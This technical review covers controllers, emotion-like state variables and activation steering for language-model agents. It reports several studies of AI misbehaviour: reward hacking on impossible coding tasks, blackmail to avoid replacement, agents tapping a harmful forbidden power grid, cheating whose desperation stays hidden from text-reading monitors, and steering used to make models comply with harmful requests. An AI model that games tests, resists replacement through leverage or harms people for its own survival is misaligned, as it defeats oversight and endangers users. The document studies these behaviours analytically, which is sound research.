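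The main comparison used 17 separate messages, each sent three times. Twelve were provocations, two tried to get the model to boast, and three were neutral. Replies written with Gubernaut had a lower average score in 15 of the 16 pairings. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 13 pairings, and 11 of those remained significant after a strict correction for running 16 tests. Sharma had said in advance that Gubernaut should score lower in all 16, so the result narrowly missed the target, and the paper reports it as a miss.

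The size of the effect varied a great deal with the model that wrote the replies:

| Model writing the replies | Average drop in reactivity | Judges finding a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

Sharma attributes the weaker effect on GPT-5.5 to a lack of room for improvement. In longer conversations, the model averaged 1.26 without the controller and 1.12 with it, on a scale that can't go below 1. This explanation seems right but may be incomplete. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.5 doesn't accept a temperature setting through its interface, so the controller could act on it only through the written instruction. If the low temperature accounts for much of the calming in the other models, its absence would also weaken the effect on GPT-5.5. Four models are too few to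 tell the two explanations apart.

Gubernaut also reduced reactivity in the longer conversations, which were five scripts of ten turns each. The gap was widest on Gemini 3.5 Flash. During the attacks in the two scripts that end with an apology, its reactivity averaged about 3.7 alone and 1.00 with the controller. The reported averages don't quite agree, however. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives a small drop in two places, about 0.14 in one and 0.22 in the other, where the scores are first averaged within each conversation. That step shouldn't change the mean, since every conversation has ten turns, so perhaps the two figures combine the judges differently.

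Judges also scored how much each reply referred to itself instead of discussing the subject. Gubernaut did better in 15 of the 16 pairings and tied in the other. In one script, which begins with flattery and then turns to contempt, Opus drifted more with Gubernaut than without it. Its self-reference rose over the conversation by 1.17 points with the controller and by 0.75 without it. The other three models drifted less with the controller.

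No human scored any of the replies. Depending on the pair, two judges scored within one point of each other 72% to 99.9% of the time, but this is easy to achieve on a five-point scale when many replies score close to 1. The correlations between judges were more modest, averaging from 0.41 to 0.79.

### What made the replies calmer?

The experiment compares the whole Gubernaut wrapper with no wrapper, so it can't show that the controller caused the difference in replies. In the baseline, the host model got a plain assistant prompt and its usual temperature. With Gubernaut, it got the controller's postures, but also a different framing prompt, a memory, and an identity document written to discourage flattery and self-promotion. That document alone could easily explain why the replies contained less self-reference.

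An accident during development suggests that this matters. The test software failed to pass valence to the controller, so P was zero on every turn and the "inhibit" posture never came on. The run still produced good results. Sharma concluded that they came from the calm default posture, the identity document and the lower temperature, and fixed the fault. In the rerun, "inhibit" came on in all 42 trials where it should have and in none of the 9 neutral ones. Both runs used earlier development models, so they can't be used to work out how much of the final result came from the static parts. But the first run shows that Gubernaut could look successful with its central mechanism switched off. Running the four final models with arousal held at zero would have taken little extra work and been very informative.

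The test also used each of the 17 messages on its own, so arousal, which is meant to build up over a conversation, had no chance to do so. For "inhibit" to affect the reply, it has to come on at the first hostile message, and a rule with no memory could do the same by adding an instruction whenever a message is hostile. The 13 significant pairings may be good evidence for the wrapper, but they are not evidence that its stored state is useful.

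Sharma argues that the state is valuable by pointing to what the paper calls the recovery signature. In the scripts that move from attack to apology, arousal rose during the attack and then fell, with all four host models. Over the three apology turns it went from 0.293 to 0.222 to 0.142 with GPT-5.5, from 0.329 to 0.262 to 0.187 with Opus, and from 0.345 to 0.280 to 0.207 with Gemini. Each drop is between 0.065 and 0.080, roughly what an equation that subtracts a constant every turn would produce.

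The four replications mostly show the same appraiser rating the same scripts four times. The user's lines were fixed in advance, and once the appraiser rates the first messages as hostile and the last ones as friendly, the equation guarantees that the curve rises and then falls. The curve would have looked nearly the same even if the host model had written gibberish. The replications differ slightly because the appraiser also takes the conversation so far into account.

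The behaviour itself doesn't rise and fall. Gemini's replies scored 1.00, the lowest possible score, while the user was attacking it, so the score couldn't drop when the user apologised. Across all four models, the median score stayed at 2 or below on every apology turn. Comparing these scores with the plain models' scores on the same turns would be more informative. If the plain models' replies also become calmer after the apology, the recovery mechanism adds little.

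Sharma doesn't claim to have settled this, and ranks a comparison with a fixed "stay calm" prompt as the most important next experiment. Sharma predicts that a fixed prompt will either wear off during a long attack or keep the model stiff after the apology, whereas Gubernaut will stay calm and then warm up again. It's a good test, but the reactivity scale may not detect the stiffness, because a calm, evidence-based reply would presumably still get a 1 even if it were cold. The experiment needs a separate rating of warmth. It also needs a version of Gubernaut that keeps every prompt but picks its posture from the current message alone, since only that comparison isolates the effect of memory.

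The paper lists several other limitations:

- Every run used the same Claude-based appraiser, so the controller may be tuned to one company's idea of what counts as hostile. A planned experiment will swap in other appraisers.
- The tests were in English, in text, and almost all about social hostility.
- Nobody has yet tried to talk the host model out of following its posture.
- The cost is an estimate (one call to a small model and about a hundred extra tokens per turn), because the logs contain no timings.

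The constants, prompts, scoring rubric and test messages are unpublished, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on a new model. Anyone can still rescore the published replies with new judges, which is valuable, but recomputing arousal exactly from the published logs requires the unpublished constants g and d.

Gubernaut Research also offers an open-source version 1.0 with a narrower purpose. It sits between an agent and the model provider and stops runaway loops before they become expensive. In the company's tests on seven model families, a looping agent cost between 4.1% and 20.2% as much with the cut-off as without it, though the percentage depends heavily on how many attempts the tester lets the unprotected agent make. The cut-off came on turn 4 in every run, so a plain counter with a limit of four would have done the same. A counter is often what a looping agent needs,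 but these tests provide no evidence for the more elaborate arousal mechanism.

### Describing the state to the model in words

Gubernaut converts its state into a command for the model. Some other designs describe the state to the model and let the model decide how to respond.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of a language model into a survival game lasting 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn and drops out when its power reaches zero. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a forbidden grid. The prompt warns that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that tapping it harms people. Agents can also give each other power. Some of the 11 models almost never tapped the grid, but others tapped it up to 36 times in one game, even when they had started with enough power to survive. Thirty-six taps yield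 360 units, while four agents need only 52 for the whole game.

Mohammadi and Yavari then added two variables. "Cortisol", which stands for guilt, rises when an agent taps the grid. "Endorphin", which stands for satisfaction, rises a lot when the agent gives power away and a little when it sits at the discussion table with other agents. Once either variable crosses a threshold, the agent's next observation includes a plain-language description of it. They report that this cut grid taps by up to 54% and raised cooperation by more than 1,000%. Some agents apologised or made amends without being told to.

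The second percentage is much less impressive than it looks, because the agents almost never cooperated to begin with. Going from one gift to eleven in every ten games would be a 1,000% increase. The 54% is also a best case. This kind of guilt comes after the act, so it can only discourage repeat taps.

The larger question is whether the guilt variable itself improves the model's behavior, or whether reading a description of guilt is enough. The model might improve just as much if the description were inserted at random moments, or if the opening prompt said that agents feel bad about harming people.

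*The Pro-Action Operator* (Gerpe, 2026), presented at ICML's LatinX in AI workshop, describes a harness that helps a language model decide when to act, wait or hand over to someone else. The harness consists of six linked thermostats, each regulating one internal drive. It puts the current state into words and adds them to the prompt without recommending an action.

The test was an iterated prisoner's dilemma with 920 cells, using models from three providers. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. One standard opponent, called Grim, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Reciprocal opponents are more forgiving and answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. With the full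 operator, how much the models cooperated varied by opponent, and the clearest difference was between Grim and the reciprocal opponents.

Differences like these don't require any thermostats. Once Grim has turned hostile, cooperating earns 0 in every remaining round and defecting earns 1, and a model can work that out from the history of the game. Gerpe claims only that such a harness is feasible. The abstract leaves open whether the architecture is necessary, whether it improves the score, and whether the results carry over to other tasks. It also doesn't rule out lexical priming, in which the words in the state description might themselves push the model towards a choice. If the description contains a word like "threat", the model may defect more often whatever the six numbers are. One way to check would be to give a model descriptions recorded during a different game, which would have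 the same vocabulary but no connection to the current game. If the model's choices still varied with the opponent in the same way, the state wasn't responsible.

Gerpe has since turned the operator into a software library called Binsai. Each drive x_i there follows the rule

x_i(t+1) = x_i + λ_i − κ_i(x_i − x_i*) + u_i + Σ W_ij(x_j − x_j*)

where λ_i is the drive's natural drift, x_i* is its target and κ_i is the strength of a spring that pulls it back there. The term u_i covers events and actions, and each W_ij sets how much another drive's deviation moves this one. In one example the drive is hunger, with a target of 0.30, a drift of 0.008 and a spring strength of 0.02. If the drift stays constant and the agent never eats, hunger settles where drift and spring cancel out, which is 0.40 above the target, at 0.70. The spring on its own doesn't restore the target, so the agent has to act.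 With six drives there can be 30 couplings between them, and it isn't surprising that the documentation describes six simultaneous drives as hard to interpret.

The same documentation also reports two less favourable follow-ups. In the first, which used a single drive in an adversarial debate, the amount of regulation didn't correlate with the improvement. The second used two drives and led to the more general conclusion that if a single number can capture how well things are going, estimating and optimising that number works better than regulation. On this account, regulation makes sense only when an agent has to balance things with no common scale, such as the tokens it uses and the errors it makes.

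A common scale is harder to avoid than that argument makes it sound. In an example from Binsai, an agent has to manage a filling context window and a backlog of tasks, and at each step it deals with whichever variable is further from its target. This rule treats a deviation of 0.1 in one variable as just as bad as 0.1 in the other. That is an exchange rate, which the designer set by choosing the units. Regulation can work without an exchange rate only while both variables are well within their limits.

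### States that act on temperature, message length or memory

*Interoceptive machine framework*, a review by Candia-Rivera (2026), describes a general version of these designs. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as hunger or a racing heart. Candia-Rivera counts a machine's variable as interoceptive only if it influences control, and calls anything the software merely records "passive telemetry". Gubernaut's arousal meets that condition because it changes the posture. But the review's examples, such as energy, heat, mechanical strain and uncertainty, all concern the machine's own condition, whereas Gubernaut's arousal is a running total of how rude the user has been.

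Candia-Rivera also points out that an agent in trouble could either lower its temperature and stick to what it knows works, or raise it and search more widely. There are biological precedents for both in the review. Gubernaut lowers the temperature under provocation, while the coding agent in the first section raises it after repeated failures. Both choices are defensible, because an insulted agent already has a decent reply available and needs to stick to it, while an agent whose tool call has failed four times needs to try something else. A designer who adds a "stress" variable therefore still has to decide whether it raises or lowers the temperature.

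*Emotion-Controlled Communication in Agent Networks* (Ruamsuk and Unger, 2025) connects the state to a single output in a small simulation with no language model. The agents have simulated electronic circuits for satisfaction, ambition and fear, and a weighted sum of these three values determines the length of each message. Each input goes through one filter that responds to its level and another that responds to how fast it changes, much like the two kinds of serotonin receptor in the worm. Fear spiked when its input jumped and stayed low when the input was smooth. The circuits worked as designed, but the agents had no task to succeed or fail at, and the experimenters decided who spoke and when.

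The state can also act on memory. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a seven-layer memory system for language-model agents, with several components named after brain mechanisms, including a NeuromodulatorEngine. A component in this position can affect behaviour only by changing which memories appear in the model's prompt. It never gives the model an instruction or changes its temperature.

Whether it has that effect in practice is unknown. The NeuromodulatorEngine runs in a private production system. To find out what each part contributes, Bering built a simulation with simplified stand-ins for 15 components and switched them off one at a time. Four of the stand-ins were constant factors that couldn't change how the memories ranked. Under a moderate load, removing any one of 14 components did not appear to reduce quality. Bering then made the simulated memories fade faster, extended the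 period from 45 to 60 days, and added more facts and questions. Under these conditions, nine removals reduced quality in all ten random runs, by up to 93.7%, and one removal improved it.

Bering calls this cooperative masking, meaning that under a light load the remaining components cover for the missing one. That could well happen in real systems, and it's a good reason to run ablations under stress, but the evidence for it is weak. The result isn't significant after correcting for testing 15 components, and five of the losses went from exactly 0% to worse than 89%. Such jumps look more like memories dropping below a cut-off in the simulation than like components sharing work.

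The tests on real questions used a scoring routine taken from the test software instead of the seven-layer system, so they don't fill the gap. The routine answered 47.7% of 500 questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for Letta and 47.2% for Mem0, two competing memory systems, and 52.2% for a model that read the entire history each time. These figures come from a corrected version that Bering issued in October 2026 after an audit of the earlier one.

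One hobbyist has gone further than any of these designers by giving an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 a simulated body. The software predicts the agent's internal state, estimates the actual state from the agent's output, and feeds the mismatch back to the model as a feeling that can grow into an urge. This signal resembles a TD error because it is the difference between the prediction and the estimate, not the estimate itself. Unlike Gubernaut, whose arousal depends mainly on what the user writes, this system has a feedback loop in which the model's text changes the state and the state changes the next text. An odd phrase could therefore, in principle, amplify itself.

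The builder warns users that the agent will behave differently than they are used to, and reports that in long runs where it seemed stalled or blocked, the model resolved conflicts between its simulated urges and its constraints much more readily. If this means that the urges tend to win, it's a safety concern, because constraints are meant to hold when the agent is frustrated. But this is one person's impression, unsupported by measurements. The agent also has memories that fade and several other language models that interrupt it at random, and either could change its behaviour over a long run even without a simulated body.

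## Can the state variables be set inside a language model?

Gubernaut and similar controllers influence a language model mainly through its prompt, which may not affect the model's behavior. Activation steering is more direct because it changes the activity inside the network. Researchers also use it to test whether a model has already developed something like state variables during training. They look for a pattern of activity that tracks, say, desperation, then strengthen it and see whether the model behaves differently.

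### From two sets of texts to one dial

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each network layer reads this list and adds to it. Steering takes three steps:

1. Run two sets of texts through the model that differ in one respect, such as calm and desperate characters, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer.
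2. Average each set and subtract one average from the other to get a direction v.
3. While the model works on new text, add v, multiplied by the strength λ, to its activity h at the same layer.

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, such as grammar, but keeps any unintended difference between them. If the desperate texts also have shorter sentences, v will partly encode sentence length.

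Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. Its activity averages (4, 3) on the desperate texts and (1, −1) on the calm ones. The difference is (3, 4), which scaled to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new coding task produces the activity h = (4, −3), which has length 5 and is at right angles to v, so it contains no desperation. Most language models rescale their activity before each block of computation, so later layers depend mainly on its direction. The table shows what those layers receive, with λ given as a fraction of the length of h.

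| λ | New activity | Task part after rescaling to length 1 | Steering part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, −3) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (4.3, −2.6) | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | (5.5, −1) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | (7, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | (34, 37) | 0.10 | 0.995 |

At 0.1, the later layers still receive almost all the information about the task, plus a weak desperation signal. At 10, they would receive nearly the same input for a coding task as for a recipe. Such input is also unlike anything those layers processed in training, so the output tends to become repetitive or meaningless.

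λ fits the definition of a modulatory variable, because one number shifts everything that later layers compute from this activity. A harness could set λ to 0.2 times the coding agent's strain before every call, and the state layer would then act inside the network.

Researchers have to find the safe range of steering strengths for each model. *The Geometry of Yes*, a LessWrong post on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), describes steering two models at their 40th layer, with the steering strength, λ, scaled to the size of each model's activity. The sweep for Qwen 2.5 32B ran from −0.5 to 0.5, but the main sweep for Gemma 3 27B ran only from −0.2 to 0.2, the range where the model was stable. Tsuda and colleagues had the same calibration problem with their much smaller networks.

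### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of such directions is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which started with 171 emotion words. For each word, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. The researchers averaged the model's activity over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. An emotion's direction is the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. The researchers also removed from these directions the patterns of activity that varied most in emotionally neutral text, and took most measurements about two thirds of the way through the network.

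The directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, and only the size of the dose varied. As the dose became dangerous, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell.

The 171 directions differ most along a dimension that correlates with human ratings of valence (0.81), and next most along one that correlates with ratings of arousal (0.66). Gubernaut's appraiser reduces a message to roughly the same two numbers. But these two dimensions account for only 26% and 15% of the variation among the directions, so a controller that passes on only valence and arousal discards most of what distinguishes the emotion concepts in this model.

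To test causation, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and steered it while it read half of the activities. The steering strength was 0.5 times the average size of the model's internal activations. The "blissful" direction raised an activity's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities were equally popular before steering, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". The experiment measured stated preferences, which are weaker evidence than a change in what the model does.

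Hong (2026) repeated this part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with public weights, and 9 of 11 checks succeeded. Llama also had emotion directions that correlated with its preferences, but it behaved differently from Claude under steering. Other models therefore seem more likely to have such directions than to respond to steering in the same way.

### Desperation, cheating and blackmail

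The behavioural tests are closer to the problem of the coding agent that keeps failing. In one of them, Claude has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used this to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking.

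Activity along the "desperate" direction was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and peaked as the model considered cheating. It fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Strain in the coding agent would follow a similar curve, but a designer wrote its update rule, whereas the language model's pattern came from training.

The researchers then steered the model on a set of similar impossible tasks. As they strengthened "desperate", the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Strengthening "calm" reduced cheating.

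The other test puts an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering toward "desperate" raised that rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. According to Anthropic, the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

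Two other directions had effects that would be hard to predict from their names. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant. A designer who wants to use such a direction as a control therefore has to measure its effect across the whole range of steering strengths.

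Desperation also didn't always show in the text. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated and its text included capitalised outbursts and open talk of cheating. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. An appraiser that reads only the text, as Gubernaut's does, would presumably have rated those replies as calm. The researchers imposed this state from outside, so the result shows that a state can influence behaviour without appearing in the text, but not how often this happens in normal use.

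Anthropic suggests monitoring such directions as an early warning. It also cautions that training a model not to express emotion could leave the state in place and teach the model to conceal it.

### Is the direction what its name says?

Three more studies steer open-weight models. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looks for states that represent the model's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steers styles of behaviour, such as organised or spontaneous, along "Behavioral Mode Axes". *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) uses a fear direction to make a model more willing to declare earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe.

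| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models steered | Four Qwen3 models and Llama 4 Scout | Seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | One Qwen2.5 model that reads images |
| Source of the direction | One question with two different opening instructions | Reasons for two opposite choices in one situation | Frightening and neutral photographs |
| Steering test | Maths questions, often only 16 | New scenarios covering 20 behaviour patterns | 65 buildings |
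| Main result | Accuracy of 25%, 38% and 44% with confidence lowered, unchanged and raised (one model) | Target choice made 9.6%, 21.3% and 82.7% of the time when steered away, unsteered and steered towards | Share of unsafe buildings found rose from 27.0% to 75.7% |

Li and colleagues studied six states in language models: awareness of evaluation, the model's confidence in its ability, perceived risk, effort, the audience's expertise, and how strictly to stick to the task. For confidence, one prompt opening describes the model as an expert mathematician and the other as a small model that often makes mistakes. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity, to tell which opening the model had received. The probe's average accuracy across the six states rose from 63% in the smallest Qwen model to nearly 100% in the two largest.

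The probe may just be detecting the words of the opening. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe identified the effort instruction perfectly from the first layer. Li and colleagues also tried the probes on different questions but kept the same openings, so that test doesn't rule this out.

Steering should be stronger evidence, but the most striking result comes from only 16 questions. Li and colleagues report in their introduction that raising confidence improved accuracy from 25% to 44%, but the 25% is the accuracy with confidence lowered. The model got 4 questions right with confidence lowered, 6 with no steering and 7 with confidence raised. In the 30-billion-parameter model, raising confidence reduced the number of correct answers from 14 to 13. Steering along the effort direction worked better in that model, cutting the average answer from 686 words to 491, with 14 correct answers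 instead of 13.

Even so, one of their findings suggests that steering may fail to set a variable that a probe can read. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe could read the audience's expertise almost perfectly, yet steering along that direction had almost no effect on how technical the answers were. Li and colleagues conclude that the network stores this information without using it to write. However, they tried only one steering strength in each direction, and in the largest model the same steering noticeably shifted the answers the wrong way.

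Li and colleagues call steering "artificial neuromodulation" because it changes the conditions under which a model computes instead of adding knowledge. Steering and neuromodulation are similar in the breadth of their effects but less similar in mechanism, because gain multiplies a neuron's existing input, while steering adds the same amount even when there is no input. They also kept λ constant within each test, whereas a neuromodulator's level changes with events.

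The Behavioral Mode Axes have much better evidence of control. Despite the name, they are continuous dials, not discrete operating modes. Liu and colleagues tested the axes on scenarios not used to build them, and almost every steered answer was still readable. Axes built from first-person choices also worked when the model carried out a task, though the average gap between the two extremes shrank from 79.6 to 67.4 percentage points.

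Steering can seem to control a model's choices when it has only made the output unreadable. For example, if a model makes the target choice 20% of the time and strong negative steering turns all its output into gibberish, the rate falls to 0%, which looks like perfect control in that direction. Some early layers appeared controllable for this reason, so when Liu and colleagues chose which layers to steer, they accepted only settings at which fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable.

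An intervention can produce the intended choice by changing the wrong variable. Liu and colleagues built one axis from written reasons for being organised or spontaneous, and another from the final answers. In a scenario with six mixed bags of groceries, steering along either axis made Llama 3.1 8B leave the groceries in their bags. The model explained that this felt flexible and spontaneous when steered with the first axis, but said it wasn't in the mood to unpack when steered with the second. The two kinds of axis were only weakly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.37, where 1 would mean identical directions. A designer whose harness recorded only the choice would think the "spontaneous" setting had worked in both cases.

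Zhou's study has the most useful controls. Zhou derived the fear direction from photographs, after three filters removed near-duplicates and any images suggesting disasters or damaged buildings. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a happiness direction had a significant effect on the building assessments. Subtracting the fear direction stopped the model from calling any building unsafe.

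Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe. Unsteered, the model found 10 of them and raised no false alarms. With fear added, it found 28, but the published statistics imply that it also called 10 of the 28 safe buildings unsafe. Zhou uses signal detection theory to measure sensitivity (d′), which is how well the model tells unsafe buildings from safe ones, and the criterion (c), which is how much evidence it needs before it calls a building unsafe. Adding fear lowered the criterion from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model needed far less evidence. Sensitivity also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model did not get better at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones.

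An engineer could get that result more simply by flagging a building at a lower probability of "unsafe", since the program already computes a probability for each of three safety labels. If sensitivity stayed at 1.52, the same criterion as with fear would find about 82% of unsafe buildings, with false alarms on about 27% of the others. With fear, the figures were 76% and 36%. This comparison matters most for anyone considering the method, though the projection relies on a small sample and the theory's bell-curve assumptions.

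The direction may also not be specific to fear. Zhou could not find a usable steering strength for sadness, so it remains possible that a general negative direction would have had the same effect. Steering only while the model described the photographs reproduced 94.4% of the effect, so the direction seems to work mostly by making the written damage report more alarming, before the model weighs the evidence.

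### Feedback across layers, not across turns

In all these experiments, the researchers picked λ in advance. A controller would adjust the push according to the remaining error. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a standard method from engineering, the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, and compute the push at layer k as

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

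Here r(k) is the gap at layer k between the average activity for desired and undesired examples, and the sum runs over all earlier layers. The first term corrects the current gap, the second responds to gaps that persist, and the third responds to how fast the gap is changing.

The first term isn't enough on its own. Suppose the gap is a single number, K_p is 0.5 and each layer adds back 0.1 of the unwanted behaviour. The gap then follows r → 0.5r + 0.1 and settles at 0.2, where each correction only cancels what the next layer adds. The integral term accumulates until it cancels the added 0.1 by itself, so the gap can reach zero. It tends to overshoot on the way, and the derivative term reduces the overshoot.

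The index k counts network layers, so this feedback runs from layer to layer, not from turn to turn in a conversation. The gaps r(k) are averages over training examples, so the vectors are fixed before anyone uses the model. If a user becomes hostile at turn 6, the model receives the same vectors as at turn 1. PID steering is therefore a better way to compute fixed steering vectors, and a state layer would still have to determine when to apply them and how strongly.

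PID steering improves modestly on simpler steering. On prompts likely to elicit toxic text, it cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama 3 8B. A comparable method with only the proportional term reached 0.68% and 1.21%, and the two methods' reported spreads over ten runs overlap. PID steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 1.8 and 0.8 points compared with no steering. Nguyen and colleagues also used it to make models comply with harmful requests they normally refuse, so its safety depends on the direction someone chooses.

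A version that runs over conversation time would be easy to write down:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + K(target − reading(t))

where the reading is the model's activity along, say, the "calm" direction at turn t. The difficulty is where to take the reading. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions mostly follow whatever the current text is about. If Claude writes a story about a terrified character, "afraid" rises for the character. The best place they found was the token just before the reply begins, where the readings correlated at 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message.

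### When the trained state and the added variable disagree

The emotion directions form when a model learns to predict human writing, in which desperate people act differently from calm ones. Later training changes how strongly the directions activate. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it increased the activation of "gloomy" and "reflective" and decreased that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Designers have to run experiments to find out what a direction means, whereas they define a variable such as strain themselves and can reset it to zero.

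Strain stays in the harness's memory until the next update, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in Claude's activity from one token to the next. The model can recover something similar by attending to earlier tokens.

Strain and the model's "desperate" activation can easily differ. Anthropic describes a long coding session in which "desperate" activated when Claude noticed that it was running out of tokens. Strain counts only failed tool calls, so it would stay at zero if every call had succeeded. The harness would then leave the agent in its normal mode with full write access, even though the steering results suggest that the agent might be more likely to cut corners in that state. The opposite error, high strain with low "desperate" activation, would mostly waste time.

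Whether the added variable or the network's own state determines behaviour probably depends on where the variable enters. A gate blocks the actions it recognises, whatever the network's internal state. A prompt such as "stay calm" competes with everything else in the context, including the failures that produced the desperation. Steering changes the trained direction itself, but later layers can rebuild the old state from earlier tokens, much as each layer adds back 0.1 in the PID example.

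None of these studies tested such a conflict. An experiment could give a coding agent impossible tasks with strain set high or low, and steer the network towards "desperate" or "calm" in each case. If the rate of cheating changed with the steering but not with strain, the state layer would have little influence on the policy.

### Why this doesn't show that a model feels anything

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion, and say that these do not imply subjective experience. A network playing a desperate character could compute what the character would do next, and do it, without feeling desperate. Steering would change the network's behaviour in the same way whether or not it felt anything.

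*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that Claude's emotion directions function much like emotions in humans and other animals. The first is that human emotions have variable patterns in the brain, while the study found one consistent direction per emotion. The second is that the directions alter Claude's output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. A model without these differences would still only resemble animals more closely in function, and steering can't settle the philosophical dispute over whether function is enough for feeling.

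Asking the model wouldn't settle it either. Its training text is full of people describing their feelings, so it could produce such descriptions in either case. Models' self-reports are unreliable even on ordinary matters. Liu and colleagues found that models' answers to personality questionnaires differed from their choices in concrete situations by an average of 22.7 percentage points.

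## When should an agent have distinct operating modes, and how should it switch?

Steering strength, arousal and strain can each take any value in a range, but some changes have no halfway setting. A coding agent either may delete files or may not. Operating modes suit changes like this, and the simplest way to organise them is a finite state machine. It consists of a list of modes, a starting mode, and a rule F that picks the next mode from the current mode q and the latest event e:

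q(t+1) = F(q(t), e(t))

Because F depends on the current mode, the same event can have different results. For example, with the coding agent's thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, a strain of 0.4 leaves the agent in whichever mode it is already in, normal or diagnosing.

A hybrid system combines a state machine with variables that change by degree. The variables trigger mode switches, and the mode in turn affects how the variables change. This feedback can trap the agent in a loop even when each rule looks sensible. Suppose the coding agent can read a folder but can't write to it. Each failed write raises strain until the harness switches the agent to "diagnose" mode, where it can use only read-only tools. The reads succeed, strain falls, and the agent returns to normal mode, where it tries a slightly different write. With the update rule given earlier, the agent repeats two failed writes and three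 successful reads indefinitely, even though it already has hysteresis. A better exit rule would keep the agent in "diagnose" until it had found a cause or asked for help.

### Nine noisy readings

Suppose a noisier version of strain produces the nine readings below. The table compares three switching rules, with N for normal and D for "diagnose". The third rule uses a single threshold but adds a minimum dwell time, so the agent must stay in a new mode for at least three readings.

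| Reading | Strain | Threshold at 0.5 | Enter above 0.6, leave below 0.4 | Threshold at 0.5, minimum dwell of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | N | N | N |
| 2 | 0.52 | D | N | D |
| 3 | 0.48 | N | N | D |
| 4 | 0.53 | D | N | D |
| 5 | 0.47 | N | N | N |
| 6 | 0.62 | D | D | N |
| 7 | 0.55 | D | D | N |
| 8 | 0.45 | N | D | N |
| 9 | 0.38 | N | N | N |
| Switches | | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The single threshold makes the agent switch six times, mostly because of fluctuations of a few hundredths. Hysteresis and the minimum dwell time both cut this to two, but they put the agent in "diagnose" at different times. The minimum dwell time limits how often the agent switches, regardless of the size of the change, so a small early fluctuation triggers "diagnose", and the agent is back in normal mode and unable to leave it when strain peaks at 0.62. With hysteresis, the agent is in "diagnose" at the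 peak because small changes don't trigger a switch, however long they last.

Hysteresis also delays switching. The agent enters "diagnose" four readings later than it would with a single threshold, which is too late if the first 0.52 was the start of a real problem. A designer can reduce the delay by making the gap between the thresholds only slightly wider than the usual noise. Emergencies need a separate trigger that bypasses both rules, such as the one that switches Gubernaut's posture after a single very hostile message.

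### Stable modes, unstable switching

An agent can be unstable even if each of its modes works when tested separately. For example, suppose an agent should keep two quantities, x and y, at zero. In mode A, each step replaces x with 2y and sets y to zero. In mode B, each step replaces y with 2x and sets x to zero.

If both quantities start at 1, two steps in mode A give (2, 0) and then (0, 0). Two steps in mode B give (0, 2) and then (0, 0), so either mode alone eliminates the error. But alternating between them gives (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16), and the error keeps doubling. Each mode increases the error before eliminating it, and the agent switches too early to reach the second step. A coding agent could have a similar problem if one mode finished tasks quickly but left bugs, and another fixed bugs but created new tasks.

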